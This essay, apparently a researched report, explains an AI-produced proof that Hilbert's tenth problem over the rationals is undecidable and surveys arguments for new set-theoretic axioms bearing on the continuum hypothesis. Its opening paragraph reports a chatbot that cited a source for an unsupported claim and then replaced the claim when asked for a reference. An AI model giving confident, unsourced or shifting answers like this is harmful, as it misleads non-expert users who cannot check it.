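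Asking a chatbot to explain or check such a paper is also risky. In an earlier experiment, Karagila discussed a different set theory paper with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini 3. Gemini's reply cited the website MathOverflow for the claim that a weaker assumption was enough for the paper's result. When Karagila asked for a reference, Gemini replaced this claim with a different one. Karagila concluded that such confident answers could easily mislead a non-expert.

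### Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions

In 1900, Hilbert asked for a process that determines "in a finite number of operations" whether a polynomial equation has a solution in integers (quoted in Koymans and Pagano, 2026, *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*). Matiyasevich's theorem of 1970 shows that no such process exists. Whether one exists for solutions in fractions remained an open question until October 2026.

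The two versions can have different answers for the same equation. For example, 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but none in integers. The equation y² = x³ − 2 has the integer solution x = 3, y = 5 and the fractional solution x = 1.29, y = −0.383. The equation x² + y² = 3 has no solution in integers or fractions.

An algorithm for integers would also have dealt with fractions, because one can write each fraction as a quotient of two integers. Mathematicians needed the reverse, a way to turn a question about integers into one about fractions. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers with few unknowns* (2026) describes the usual strategy, which is to define the integers by an equation. A simpler property shows what this means. A fraction t is at least 0 exactly when

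t = a² + b² + c² + d²

has a solution in fractions a, b, c and d. With a similar equation for "t is an integer", one could take any polynomial equation and add the condition that every unknown is an integer. An algorithm for fractions would then decide all equations in integers, which is impossible.

Nobody could find such an equation. Julia Robinson defined the integers among the fractions in 1949, but her definition uses both "for every fraction" and "for some fraction", and an equation with unknowns can express only "for some fraction". In 2016 Jochen Koenigsmann found an equation for the opposite property, that t is not an integer. In July 2026, *ℚ∖ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 7 unknowns* reduced the number of unknowns, not counting t, to seven. The original problem was still open at that time.

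A conjecture by Barry Mazur also gave a reason to think that the integers have no such equation. It says that if one plots all the fractional solutions of a system of polynomial equations and adds their limit points, the picture has only finitely many separate pieces. An equation for the integers would lead to a picture with infinitely many.

### The proof by elliptic curves

OpenAI's proof represents integers by points on an elliptic curve instead of defining them among the fractions. One such curve is y² = x³ − 2. Two points on an elliptic curve can be added to get a third, and on this one, adding (3, 5) to itself gives (1.29, −0.383). The proof uses a different curve and points whose coordinates have the form a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. A suitable collection of these points consists of the multiples nP of a single point P, so nP can represent the integer n.

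Adding points then adds the integers they represent, but the proof also has to express multiplication, which it does using remainders. If two points nP and mP both equal the zero point modulo a prime, a ratio formed from their coordinates has the same remainder as n/m modulo that prime. An equation between integers can therefore be checked modulo one prime after another.

Stating facts about remainders with equations over the fractions requires a test that Thanases Pheidas introduced. The test is a system of equations that depends on a number b, and b passes if the system has a solution. Every integer passes. A fraction in lowest terms can pass only if every odd prime divides its denominator an even number of times, so 7/9 might pass but 7/3 cannot. To make sure that 3 does not divide the denominator of a number a, one applies the test to 3a². If a is 1/3, for example, then 3a² is also 1/3,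 which fails.

If two whole numbers of limited size agree modulo enough primes, they are equal. For example, two whole numbers below 1,000 that have the same remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 must be equal, because their difference is a multiple of 1,001 and smaller than 1,000. The number of digits in the coordinates of nP grows like n², while n itself has only about log n digits. The proof ties the primes in its checks to those much larger coordinates. A false solution would then require a non-zero difference divisible by so many primes that this is possible only for a limited range of n.

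Sun (2026), in *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, builds on OpenAI's work and shows why the remaining false solutions do no harm. Suppose an algorithm for fractions existed. To decide one of a suitable family of equations in integers, run two searches at the same time:

- The first tries integers until it finds a solution.
- The second repeatedly asks the algorithm whether the version in fractions has a solution that represents integers outside a certain range, and widens the range each time.

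If the equation has a solution in integers, the first search will find one. The second search will never get the answer "no" in this case, because in this family of equations one solution leads to others of any size. If the equation has no solution, the version in fractions has only false solutions, so the algorithm returns "no" once the range is wide enough. Together, the two searches would decide the whole family, which no algorithm can do. Sun also proved that the problem is already undecidable for equations with 38 unknowns, whereas OpenAI's proof gave no limit on the number of unknowns.

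### Unconfirmed steps and later work

The original proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the October release, which Leech and colleagues described on 10 October as unconfirmed. To understand the proof, Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) wrote a much shorter version with the help of AI, *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?*, which replaces the three hardest parts with known conjectures.

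| What the proof needs | Conjecture in the short version | What OpenAI used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pheidas's test accepts every integer | Certain parts of the Shafarevich–Tate groups of elliptic curves are finite | A new "2-converse" theorem about elliptic curves |
| Numbers that pass the test involve enough primes | The abc conjecture | A much weaker bound, based on a new result about the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture |
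| Enough primes of a special kind exist | Dickson's conjecture | A version of the Green–Tao theorem on patterns in the primes |

A Shafarevich–Tate group measures how often certain equations have solutions in the real numbers and modulo every whole number, but none in fractions. According to the abc conjecture, if a + b = c and the three numbers have no common factor, c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide them. Dickson's conjecture generalises the twin prime conjecture.

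The two unconfirmed results are the 2-converse theorem and the work on the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture. An error in either could leave a gap in OpenAI's proof, but the short version depends on neither, so the answer would still follow from three conjectures that number theorists already took seriously. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also found that the overall strategy came from Pheidas, whom OpenAI's paper does not cite despite using the same test.

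Other mathematicians soon built on the result. On 5 November two AI-generated preprints proposed an equation that does define the integers among the fractions. One relies on three of OpenAI's papers, and the other is self-contained. Kozachinskiy and colleagues then modified their version to produce such an equation, still assuming the three conjectures. Later that month, *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026) treated both OpenAI's theorem and the existence of a defining equation as established, and studied numbers of the form a + b√2, a + b√3 and a + b√6. If the defining equation is correct, Mazur's conjecture is false. OpenAI's theorem does not imply this, because its proof avoids defining the integers.

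The PP result has had no comparable follow-up. Number theorists could recognise Pheidas's strategy in the new proof, which gave them somewhere to start, but Karagila could not find a strategy in the preprint on PP.

The theorem about fractions rules out a single algorithm for deciding which equations have solutions. It does not settle whether a particular equation has one, and mathematicians can still solve individual equations by special methods. As with other undecidable families, the theorem also implies that if ZFC is consistent, some equations have no solution in fractions but ZFC cannot prove that they have none.

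### Other logic results in the release

Fortnow's list includes several more results in logic. One is the rigidity of the Turing degrees, which classify problems by how hard they are to compute. Two problems have the same degree if a computer given the answers to either one could solve the other. Rigidity means that any rearrangement of the degrees changes which are harder than which, so each degree has a unique place in the ordering.

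Another entry concerns Saharon Shelah's categoricity conjecture. A theory is categorical in a given infinite size if all its models of that size have the same structure. For example, any two vector spaces over the rational numbers of the same uncountable size have the same structure. Shelah conjectured that, for a very broad class of theories, if a theory is categorical in one sufficiently large size, it is categorical in all larger sizes.

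Two further entries are about algorithmic undecidability. One shows that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution, even if it is guaranteed to have at most one. The other constructs flows of a viscous fluid, driven by an outside force, that can carry out any computation. Cardona, Miranda and their colleagues obtained this kind of result for ideal fluids in 2021, and the new entry extends it to the Navier–Stokes equations. Fortnow quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the release's results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

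## How mathematicians have argued for new axioms

Set theorists were looking for ways to settle the continuum hypothesis (CH) even before they knew it was independent of ZFC. So far, new axioms have been more successful at settling simpler questions about definable sets of real numbers, which many set theorists now consider answered.

### Gödel's programme

Gödel published an essay on CH in 1947 and revised it in 1964. He had already shown that ZFC cannot refute CH, and in 1947 he correctly expected that ZFC could not prove it either. He still thought CH was either true or false, and probably false. In his view, ZFC was an incomplete description of the sets, and mathematicians should look for further axioms that would decide CH.

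Gödel allowed two kinds of reason for accepting an axiom. An intrinsic reason is that the axiom only spells out what we already mean by a set. On the usual picture, sets form in stages. The first stage is empty, each new stage contains every set one can make from members of the stage before, and the stages never end. If an inaccessible cardinal exists, the stages continue past a stage that already satisfies all the axioms of ZFC. Gödel thought the picture justified this, because there is no reason for stages that never end to stop there.

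An extrinsic reason to accept an axiom is that it has good consequences, much as physicists accept a theory because its predictions come true. Gödel particularly valued consequences that mathematicians can check independently, such as a theorem that is easy to prove with the new axiom and that they later prove without it.

It is unclear which axioms intrinsic reasons can support. Maddy (1988) writes in *Believing the Axioms. II* that even the most sceptical supporters of large cardinals accept that continuing the stages is part of the concept of set. Stronger large cardinal axioms are harder to justify from this concept, and Bagaria and Ternullo (2023) review principles proposed to motivate them in *Intrinsic Justification for Large Cardinals and Structural Reflection*. Barton, Ternullo and Venturi argue in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory* that the distinction between intrinsic and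 extrinsic reasons is not precise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (2013) avoids the idea of a self-evident axiom because mathematicians disagree about what is self-evident. They agree much more often about which of two statements is more evident. For example, hardly anyone would find Goodstein's theorem more obvious than the claim that Peano arithmetic proves no false Σ⁰₁ statement, although the two are equivalent over a weak theory.

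### A question about definable sets

The Borel sets are those built from intervals by taking complements and combining countably many sets at a time. Borel sets also exist in the plane and in space, and each can be projected onto the line, like a shadow. The projective sets are those obtained from Borel sets by taking projections and complements finitely many times. They include nearly every set of real numbers that comes up in ordinary mathematics.

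A projective set larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the real line would be a definable counterexample to CH. Cantor showed that a closed set cannot have an intermediate size, and later mathematicians extended this result to projections of Borel sets. In 1925 Nikolai Luzin wrote that nobody would ever know whether it holds for all projective sets.

ZFC cannot settle whether any projective set has a size strictly between that of the integers and that of the real numbers. CH holds among Gödel's constructible sets, so no set there has an intermediate size. But extending that model by Cohen's method to make CH false produces a model in which the original real numbers form a projective set of intermediate size.

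The answer that set theorists now favour comes from infinite games. Two players agree on a set A of infinite sequences of whole numbers, then take turns choosing whole numbers forever. The first player wins if the resulting sequence is in A, and otherwise the second player wins. A set is determined if one player has a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing numbers that guarantees a win whatever the opponent does.

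Some sets are easily shown to be determined, such as those where any win for the first player is certain after finitely many moves. If the first player has no winning strategy at the start, the second player can always reply so that the first player still has none. The first player then never reaches a position where the win is certain, so the second player wins. David Gale and Frank Stewart proved this in 1953, and also used the axiom of choice to construct a set that is not determined. In 1975 Donald Martin proved in ZFC that every Borel set is determined. ZFC cannot prove the same for all projections of Borel sets. Projective determinacy (PD) is the axiom that every projective set is determined.

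Morton Davis found in 1964 how to use such games to answer the question about size. Let A be a set of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, which can stand for real numbers. The first player writes a finite block of digits (possibly empty), the second player adds a single digit, and they continue in this way. The first player wins if the complete sequence is in A.

If the first player has a winning strategy and follows it, every sequence of digits the second player might choose produces a member of A. Different sequences produce different members, because the results differ at the first digit where the second player chose differently. There are as many such sequences as real numbers, so A is as large as the whole real line.

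Now suppose that the second player has a winning strategy, and take any sequence x in A. Some game played with this strategy reaches a position where the digits so far agree with x, but whatever further block of x the first player writes, the second player replies with a digit that differs from the next digit of x. Otherwise the first player could follow x forever and win. We can reconstruct the rest of x from that position one digit at a time, because each next digit is the opposite of the second player's reply. Each member of A is therefore determined by a finite position, and there are only as many positions as whole numbers, so A is no larger than the set of whole numbers.

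If A is projective, then by PD one of the players has a winning strategy, so A cannot have an intermediate size. A different game shows that under PD every projective set also has a well-defined length.

### Why many set theorists accept determinacy

Nobody accepted PD on the grounds that it seemed obvious. Maddy quotes Yiannis Moschovakis, one of its main supporters, as writing that "no one claims direct intuitions" for or against such axioms. Martin compared PD to a theoretical hypothesis in physics and thought its consequences looked right.

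One of those consequences resembled a successful prediction. A class of sets has the reduction property if, whenever two of its sets overlap, one can shrink them to two sets in the class that don't overlap but together cover the same points. By the 1930s, mathematicians knew that the complements of shadows of Borel sets have this property and the shadows do not. They also knew that the shadows of those complements have the property, but the complements of these new shadows do not. Among the constructible sets, all later levels follow this second pattern. Many people, including Gödel, expected the true pattern to keep alternating.

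Moschovakis had a natural argument for alternation that failed at one step. John Addison discussed both possibilities in a talk in 1967, and about a month later mathematicians found that determinacy supplies the missing step at every level. So an axiom introduced for other reasons confirmed what they already expected, although they expected it partly because that pattern looked more natural.

Large cardinals added a different kind of support. An uncountable cardinal κ is measurable if one can sort its subsets into "large" and "small" so that

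- of every set and its complement, exactly one is large;
- no single point is large;
- whenever one splits a large set into fewer than κ pieces, one of the pieces is large.

In 1970 Martin proved that if a measurable cardinal exists, all shadows of Borel sets are determined, including the Borel sets themselves. Five years later Martin proved the Borel case in ZFC alone, which is the kind of independent check Gödel had in mind. In the 1980s Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin proved that a stronger axiom, the existence of infinitely many Woodin cardinals, implies PD. According to *Gödel's Program in Set Theory* (Müller and Sargsyan, 2024), adding a measurable cardinal above the Woodin cardinals extends the result about size to every set of real numbers in L(ℝ), the smallest model of ZF that contains all the ordinals and real numbers. The projective sets are a small part of this model.

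Assuming that every set is constructible settles the same questions with different answers, so one could object that preferring PD is a matter of taste. The best reply is another theorem by Steel and Woodin, which shows that if there are arbitrarily large Woodin cardinals, forcing cannot change the truth of any statement about L(ℝ), and so of any statement about projective sets. Shoenfield's theorem guarantees this only for Σ¹₂ and Π¹₂ statements. With enough large cardinals, PD holds and forcing, the method behind most independence proofs, no longer works on questions about projective sets.

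According to the encyclopedia, the case for determinacy is the strongest current example of an extrinsic justification. It does not persuade everyone, and it is fairly common to accept ZFC but hold that there is no objective choice between axioms that go beyond it.

### Why large cardinals leave CH open

Gödel had hoped that large cardinals would decide CH as well. In 1967 Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay proved that measurable cardinals do not. They showed that a measurable cardinal κ stays measurable after any forcing with fewer than κ conditions, and forcings of this size can make CH true or false.

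Forcing may add new subsets of κ, and we have to sort these into large and small too. Let X be a new subset. For each ordinal α below κ, some condition determines whether α is in X. There are fewer than κ conditions, so a single condition must do this for a large set of ordinals α. That set splits into the ordinals the condition puts in X and those it leaves out. One of these two parts is large, so under this condition X either contains an old large set or is disjoint from one. Every condition has an extension of this kind, so by genericity one of them holds in the enlarged model. We can then call X large if it contains an old large set and small if it is disjoint from one.

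A measurable cardinal is therefore compatible with both CH and its negation. Müller and Sargsyan write that the same is true of all other known large cardinal axioms. Large cardinals do rule out counterexamples to CH in L(ℝ), but CH is about all sets of real numbers, including those outside L(ℝ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of independence that help explain the difference. Adding a large cardinal axiom strengthens ZFC and yields new Π⁰₁ consequences, such as the consistency of ZFC. A calculation could in principle refute one of these consequences, and with it the axiom. Shoenfield's theorem implies that adding CH or its negation yields no new Π⁰₁ consequences, so no calculation could count against one and not the other.

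### Axioms that make CH false

The first infinite size above that of the whole numbers is ℵ₁, and the next is ℵ₂. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers. The most developed case against it comes from forcing axioms.

In forcing, a generic set meets every requirement on a given list. If the list is countable, ZFC already proves that such a set exists. A forcing axiom says that one also exists for lists of ℵ₁ requirements, for certain kinds of forcing. The motivation is that the universe of sets should be as rich as possible, so for any list of ℵ₁ requirements that a set added by these kinds of forcing would meet, it should already contain a set that meets them.

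The forcing axiom then implies that CH is false. Suppose CH were true, so that there were only ℵ₁ real numbers. For each real number r, consider the requirement that a real number x differ from r. Any finite string of digits of x can be extended to meet this requirement by choosing a later digit that disagrees with r. There are only ℵ₁ requirements, so by the forcing axiom some x meets them all. This x would differ from every real number, including itself, which is impossible.

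Two stronger forcing axioms, the proper forcing axiom and the still stronger Martin's maximum, each imply that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers, and therefore exactly one infinite size between that of the whole numbers and that of the reals.

In the 1990s Woodin proposed another axiom with this consequence, called (*). Assuming large cardinals exist, it means roughly that a statement of a certain simple form about sets with at most ℵ₁ members is already true if forcing can make it true. For about twenty years nobody knew whether (*) was compatible with Martin's maximum. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that a slightly stronger form of Martin's maximum implies (*).

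The discovery that two axioms with such different definitions are related is encouraging for opponents of CH. But both axioms express the idea that there should be as many sets as possible of size ℵ₁, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were based on unrelated ideas. Both also have the awkward consequence that a set of size ℵ₁ has no more subsets than the set of whole numbers, although it has more members.

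The proper forcing axiom has given unexpected support to determinacy. Its definition does not mention games or definable sets, yet Steel proved that it implies determinacy for all sets in L(ℝ) (recalled in Blue, Larson and Sargsyan 2026, *The failure of square at all uncountable cardinals*). The leading axiom on the other side of the dispute about CH also implies PD, so set theorists who disagree about CH can still agree about projective sets.

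### Ultimate-L

Woodin once argued against CH but later developed a case for it. His case starts from Gödel's constructible universe, in which CH is true and sets are unusually easy to analyse. Few set theorists believe that all sets are constructible, because Dana Scott proved in 1961 that this would rule out measurable cardinals. Set theorists have since built similar models that do contain measurable cardinals, and others that contain many Woodin cardinals, and CH holds in these models too. But each model has a limit on the large cardinals it can contain, and nobody knows how to build one with a supercompact cardinal, which is much stronger. Woodin proposed that the universe of all sets might be the final model of this kind, Ultimate-L.

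The exact axiom, V = Ultimate-L, uses another of Gödel's ideas. A set is ordinal definable if some formula, with finitely many ordinals as parameters, picks it out. HOD consists of the sets that are ordinal definable and whose members, members of members, and so on are too. V is the universe of all sets. The axiom has two parts:

- There are Woodin cardinals beyond every size.
- If a statement of the form "some stage of the universe has property P" is true, it is also true in the HOD of some model L(A, ℝ), where A is a "universally Baire" set.

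L(A, ℝ) is like L(ℝ) but also contains A, and the universally Baire sets are a broad class of well-behaved sets of real numbers. Müller and Sargsyan explain how CH follows. The negation of CH has the form described in the second part, because an early stage of the universe contains all the relevant sets. So if CH were false, it would be false in one of these HODs. But given the Woodin cardinals, CH holds in all of them, so CH is true.

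Whether to take this axiom seriously depends largely on two conjectures. Woodin proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, which is stronger than a supercompact one, V is either very close to HOD or very far from it. If V is close to HOD, every singular cardinal above the extendible one is also singular in HOD, and the next larger cardinal is the same in HOD as in V. An infinite cardinal is singular if a set of that size can be split into fewer than that many smaller sets, and regular otherwise. For example, the first size above all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂, … is singular because it is the limit of a countable list of smaller sizes. If V is far from HOD, every regular cardinal above the extendible one is measurable in HOD.

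The HOD Conjecture is that ZFC plus an extendible cardinal proves that V is close to HOD. The stronger Ultimate-L Conjecture is, roughly, that an extendible cardinal guarantees a model inside HOD that is close to V and satisfies V = Ultimate-L. If this is right, V = Ultimate-L is compatible with essentially all the large cardinals that set theorists have studied, so it avoids the objection that led them to reject Gödel's axiom that every set is constructible.

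Unlike CH, the HOD Conjecture is a Σ⁰₁ statement, the claim that a certain proof exists. It must be provable if it is true, as Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke (2024) point out in *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture*. Refuting it is harder because its negation is a consistency statement. By Gödel's second theorem, a refutation has to assume something stronger, and people would first have to believe that this assumption is consistent.

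Resolving the two conjectures would not by itself settle CH. A proof of both would make V = Ultimate-L a much better candidate for an axiom, but set theorists would still have to decide whether to accept it. A refutation would remove the main reason to think the axiom fits with strong large cardinals, but it would not show that CH is false.

### Exacting cardinals

Aguilera and colleagues introduced exacting cardinals, a new kind of large cardinal that may provide such a refutation. Many strong large cardinal axioms assert the existence of an elementary embedding, a map from one class of sets to another that preserves the truth of every statement about its members. In 1968 William Reinhardt proposed that such a map might exist from the whole universe to itself and move some sets. Kenneth Kunen soon proved that the axiom of choice rules this out. Exacting cardinals are based on a weaker version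 of Reinhardt's idea that is compatible with choice. If λ is exacting, then every later stage of the universe has a suitable part with an elementary embedding into the whole stage. The embedding fixes λ but moves some ordinals below it.

The existence of these cardinals implies that V is not HOD. If λ is exacting, a countable list of smaller ordinals leads up to it, so it is singular. Suppose that HOD also contained a list of fewer than λ smaller ordinals leading up to λ. HOD has a definable ordering, so we can let c be the first such list, which is then definable from λ alone. Since j fixes λ, it fixes c. We can choose j so that it also fixes every ordinal up to the length of c, and then it must fix each entry of c. But j moves every ordinal between the first one it moves and λ, and c has entries there. So HOD contains no such list, and λ is regular in HOD although it is singular in V.

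If V is close to HOD, a singular cardinal above an extendible one cannot be regular in HOD. If there were an exacting cardinal above an extendible one, V would therefore be far from HOD. So if this combination is consistent with ZFC, the HOD Conjecture is false, and so is the Ultimate-L Conjecture. Set theorists generally believe that exacting and extendible cardinals are each consistent with ZFC, but this does not show that the combination is consistent. Aguilera and colleagues derived its consistency only by assuming the consistency of very strong axioms that contradict the axiom of choice, and there is no consensus that those axioms are consistent.

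The order of the two cardinals matters. According to *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025), an exacting cardinal below an extendible one does not conflict with the conjecture, as long as another standard assumption is consistent.

In September 2026, *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (Lücke and Poveda, 2026) still listed as open the question of whether ZFC rules out an exacting cardinal above an extendible one. Lücke and Poveda tested one consequence of this combination, that there is a model of ZFC with arbitrarily large exacting cardinals. They obtained such a model from a more widely accepted assumption, so the combination passed this test.

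Other recent results narrow the possibilities without deciding between them. Blue and colleagues constructed a model of ZFC in which V is far from HOD. Any proof that V is close to HOD must therefore use large cardinals, as the HOD Conjecture allows. Their model contains no supercompact cardinal, so it does not refute the conjecture. *HOD-supercompactness and the optimality of Woodin's HOD dichotomy* (Jakob, Kaplan and Poveda, November 2026) refuted a smaller conjecture of Woodin's, about cases where the next cardinal after a singular cardinal differs between HOD and V.

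Aguilera and colleagues think that set theorists will have to revise their picture of large cardinals whether or not the combination is consistent. If it is consistent, the HOD Conjecture is false. If it is inconsistent, two natural axioms that each seem harmless contradict each other.

### Feferman's doubt

All these arguments assume that there is something to find out. In a 2011 lecture, Solomon Feferman argued that CH is not a definite mathematical problem. He thought we have a clear idea of the whole numbers, but not of an arbitrary set of real numbers. CH refers to all such sets and to all possible pairings between them. Feferman doubted that anyone could make the notion of an arbitrary set precise without changing it.

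Feferman also proposed a formal test. In ordinary logic "CH or not CH" is trivially true, but he used a system that assumes "P or not P" only for statements about domains it treats as definite. He conjectured that this system would not prove "CH or not CH", even with the real numbers as one of its definite domains. Michael Rathjen proved this conjecture in 2016.

The theorem shows that Feferman's position is coherent, but it is unlikely to persuade his opponents, because they disagree with him about whether the collection of all sets of real numbers is definite. If one also treats that collection as definite, the system immediately proves "CH or not CH".

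### The multiverse and the dream solution

Joel David Hamkins draws a different conclusion from the independence of CH. *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011) defends set-theoretic pluralism, the view that there are many equally legitimate universes of sets, with CH true in some and false in others. Set theorists can use forcing to move from any universe to a larger one where CH is true, then to a still larger one where it is false, and so on. On this view, CH is no longer an open problem because the answer is what set theorists already know, in great detail, about how it behaves across these universes.

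Hamkins (2012), in *Is the dream solution of the continuum hypothesis attainable?*, argues that the traditional kind of answer to the continuum hypothesis (CH) is now out of reach. In this "dream solution", someone finds a new axiom that everyone considers obviously true, and then proves that it decides CH. Set theorists have worked for decades in universes where CH holds and in others where it fails, and have found nothing wrong with either kind. Hamkins predicts that they would therefore stop considering the axiom obvious once they knew that it ruled out one kind.

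In 1986 Chris Freiling argued for a new axiom by asking readers to imagine assigning a countable set f(x) of real numbers to every real number x, then throwing two darts at the number line. The first lands at x and the second at y. A countable set is a negligible part of the line, so y will almost certainly not be in f(x). The order of the throws should not matter, so x will almost certainly not be in f(y) either. Freiling's axiom is that for every such f, there is at least one pair x and y where y is not in f(x) and x is not in f(y).

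The axiom implies that CH is false. If CH were true, one could arrange the real numbers in an order where each has only countably many before it. Let f(x) be the set of numbers up to and including x in this order. Of any two numbers, one comes before the other, so one dart always lands in the set assigned to the other, which contradicts the axiom. In Hamkins's experience, many mathematicians like the axiom until they learn that it refutes CH, and then change their minds. Specialists object that the intuition about darts is unreliable for sets that have no well-defined length or area.

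Hamkins's second example is the principle that a smaller set always has fewer subsets than a larger one, which does not decide CH. Many mathematicians outside set theory find this principle obvious, and it is consistent with ZFC if ZFC is consistent. Almost all set theorists reject it as an axiom because they know of too many universes in which it fails, including those where the forcing axioms hold.

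This is a prediction about how people will react rather than a proof, and PD is a partial exception. Set theorists also know universes where PD fails, yet many accept PD. Those universes lack the large cardinals that imply PD, which gives a reason to regard them as incomplete. CH is different because universes where it holds and universes where it fails can have the same large cardinals. Hamkins challenges anyone with an answer to CH to explain what is wrong with the universes where the opposite answer holds, and neither CH's supporters nor its opponents have yet given a generally accepted explanation.

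### A history in which CH became an axiom

Hamkins (2024), in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, imagines mathematics developing in a different order. Newton and Leibniz based calculus on infinitely small quantities but never made clear what these were. In Hamkins's version, they place these quantities in a second number system, the hyperreal numbers, which contains the real numbers, obeys the same laws and fills every gap that one can describe with countably many numbers. Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that calculus works on this basis. In the imagined history, the hyperreals become as familiar as the real numbers.

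Around 1900, mathematicians were looking for axioms that would pin down each of their number systems uniquely. ZFC does this for the real numbers but not for the hyperreals. If CH holds, there is exactly one smallest system of the required kind, up to a relabelling of its members, whereas there are several if it fails. Someone in Zermelo's position would have had a strong reason to make CH an axiom. Had that happened, universes without CH would have looked like curiosities when Cohen's method arrived, much as universes without the axiom of choice look to many mathematicians today.

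Hamkins acknowledges that the imaginary mathematicians might have left CH off the list. In 1977 Jean Esterle found a system of this kind that fits inside all the others and can be characterised uniquely without CH, and the mathematicians might have chosen it as the true system of hyperreals. Hamkins replies that when CH fails, other systems have equally natural claims to be the true one.

Even so, the story shows how much an extrinsic reason can depend on what mathematicians happen to need. The theorem about hyperreals is also true in our history, but it persuades few people to accept CH, because calculus developed without hyperreals. Hamkins takes this as further support for pluralism. Someone who believes in a single universe of sets could instead count the theorem as another argument for CH.

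## Whether a stronger prover could settle an independent question

The history of arguments for new axioms does not rule out a good answer to the continuum hypothesis (CH). Perhaps there is a reason to accept one answer that set theorists have not been clever enough to find, and a more powerful AI system would find it.

### Extrapolating from past successes

Predictions about what AI cannot do in mathematics have proved unreliable. In an interview with Epoch AI at the beginning of 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said the models of the time were at about the level of a contest problem. The unit-distance proof came in May. According to the blogger Alberto, Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, apparently including Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution about five weeks later, and a proof of the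 Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects what mathematicians wrote just after OpenAI's October release. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, found almost all of the field's major open problems on the list and had expected this to happen about a year later.

AI's record on open problems is a good reason not to assume it will fail on a problem that has a proof or a refutation. But the continuum hypothesis (CH) has neither in ZFC, so even a more capable prover could not settle it from those axioms.

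AI has also made progress on other problems that people have suspected of being independent. One is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how few colours are enough to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours. Fortnow's list of October results includes a proof that five are not enough, which leaves six or seven. But this problem is much closer to arithmetic than CH is. Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős proved, using the axiom of choice, that if every finite set of points can be coloured this way with six colours, so can the whole plane. Whether six are enough is therefore a Π⁰₁ question about finite sets of points, and forcing cannot change the answer.

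A better version of the argument is based on general ability. AI systems have moved from school contests to research, from finding examples to proving general theorems, and then to proving independence, as with the Partition Principle. At each stage, some people expected the next kind of task to require something machines lacked, and arguing for an axiom might be another such task that AI systems learn to do.

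AI may learn to choose the right axiom, but in its past successes a correct answer was a proof or an object that somebody could check. Even when the tasks changed, a system could still discover that it was wrong. A system that argues for an axiom may produce equally persuasive arguments for and against the continuum hypothesis, and no checker can determine which to discard. So past successes are stronger evidence that AI will get better at everything related to the question, such as finding what an axiom implies, than that it will choose the right axiom.

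AI has no known failures at choosing axioms either. Most of the problems OpenAI tried for its October release yielded no published result. Henry Wilton, another contributor to the collection of reactions, complained that the company had not explained how it chose the problems, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concerned new axioms. None of the logic results that Fortnow lists is about CH or proposes an axiom. Most likely nobody asked the model for such a result, because a company that wants to show what its model can do will prefer problems where success is unmistakable.

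### Testing axioms by their consequences

A prover could still contribute to the debate about CH without choosing an axiom. It could use ordinary theorem proving to look for the kind of consequences Gödel valued, which follow from a proposed axiom and which mathematicians can later prove without it.

There is already a good candidate. A Laver table is a multiplication table for the numbers from 1 to 2ⁿ. Two rules determine it completely:

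- a ∗ 1 = a + 1, except that 2ⁿ ∗ 1 = 1;
- a ∗ (b ∗ 1) = (a ∗ b) ∗ (a ∗ 1).

In the table with four numbers, the first row is 2, 4, 2, 4, which repeats after two places. With eight numbers, it is 2, 4, 6, 8, 2, 4, 6, 8, which repeats after four. The repeating block reaches length 16 in the table with 512 numbers. Randall Dougherty showed that the first table where it reaches length 32, if there is one, is too large for any computer to store.

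Richard Laver proved that the length of the blocks grows without limit, but his proof assumes one of the strongest large cardinal axioms ever proposed. Blue notes in *What is it to be a solution to Cantor's Continuum Problem?* that nobody knows whether ZFC is enough, although nobody doubts the result. The result is that for every m, some table has a block longer than m, which is a Π⁰₂ statement. If an AI system proved it in ZFC, that would confirm a consequence of the axiom for finite tables. If the system proved in ZFC that the blocks stop growing, that would show the axiom to be inconsistent.

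Shoenfield's theorem implies that no test of this kind can favour CH itself over its negation. Stronger axioms that decide CH have testable consequences, but axioms that decide it in opposite ways may share those consequences. For example, the proper forcing axiom implies that CH is false and V = Ultimate-L implies that it is true, but both imply projective determinacy. Confirming a consequence of determinacy would therefore support them equally.

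A prover could also look for contradictions. Kunen refuted Reinhardt's axiom within a few years, and a strong AI system could try to refute every large cardinal axiom. Failed attempts would be some evidence that an axiom is consistent. Mathematicians trust ZFC partly because nobody has found a contradiction in a century of use. If a system that had solved most of the open problems in set theory spent a great deal of computing time trying to refute an axiom and failed, that would provide similar evidence much faster. The strength of this evidence would depend on whether the system had found contradictions in other axioms that were known to be inconsistent but looked just as harmless.

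### What an answer to the HOD Conjecture would change

A prover would have more specific work to do on Woodin's case for CH, because that case depends on precise mathematical conjectures. One is the HOD Conjecture, roughly that if an extendible cardinal exists, the universe V is close to HOD.

A proof of the conjecture would also rule out an exacting cardinal above an extendible one. A system might find a contradiction in that combination directly, but this would not prove the conjecture, which could fail in other ways. For example, Gabriel Goldberg showed that it is false if ZFC is consistent with both a strongly compact cardinal and an elementary embedding of HOD into itself that moves some sets.

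A refutation would depend on the consistency of some stronger theory, so people would still have to decide whether to trust that theory. Aguilera and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone can substantially weaken the assumption behind their own route to a refutation, and the other known routes also rely on assumptions whose consistency is in doubt.

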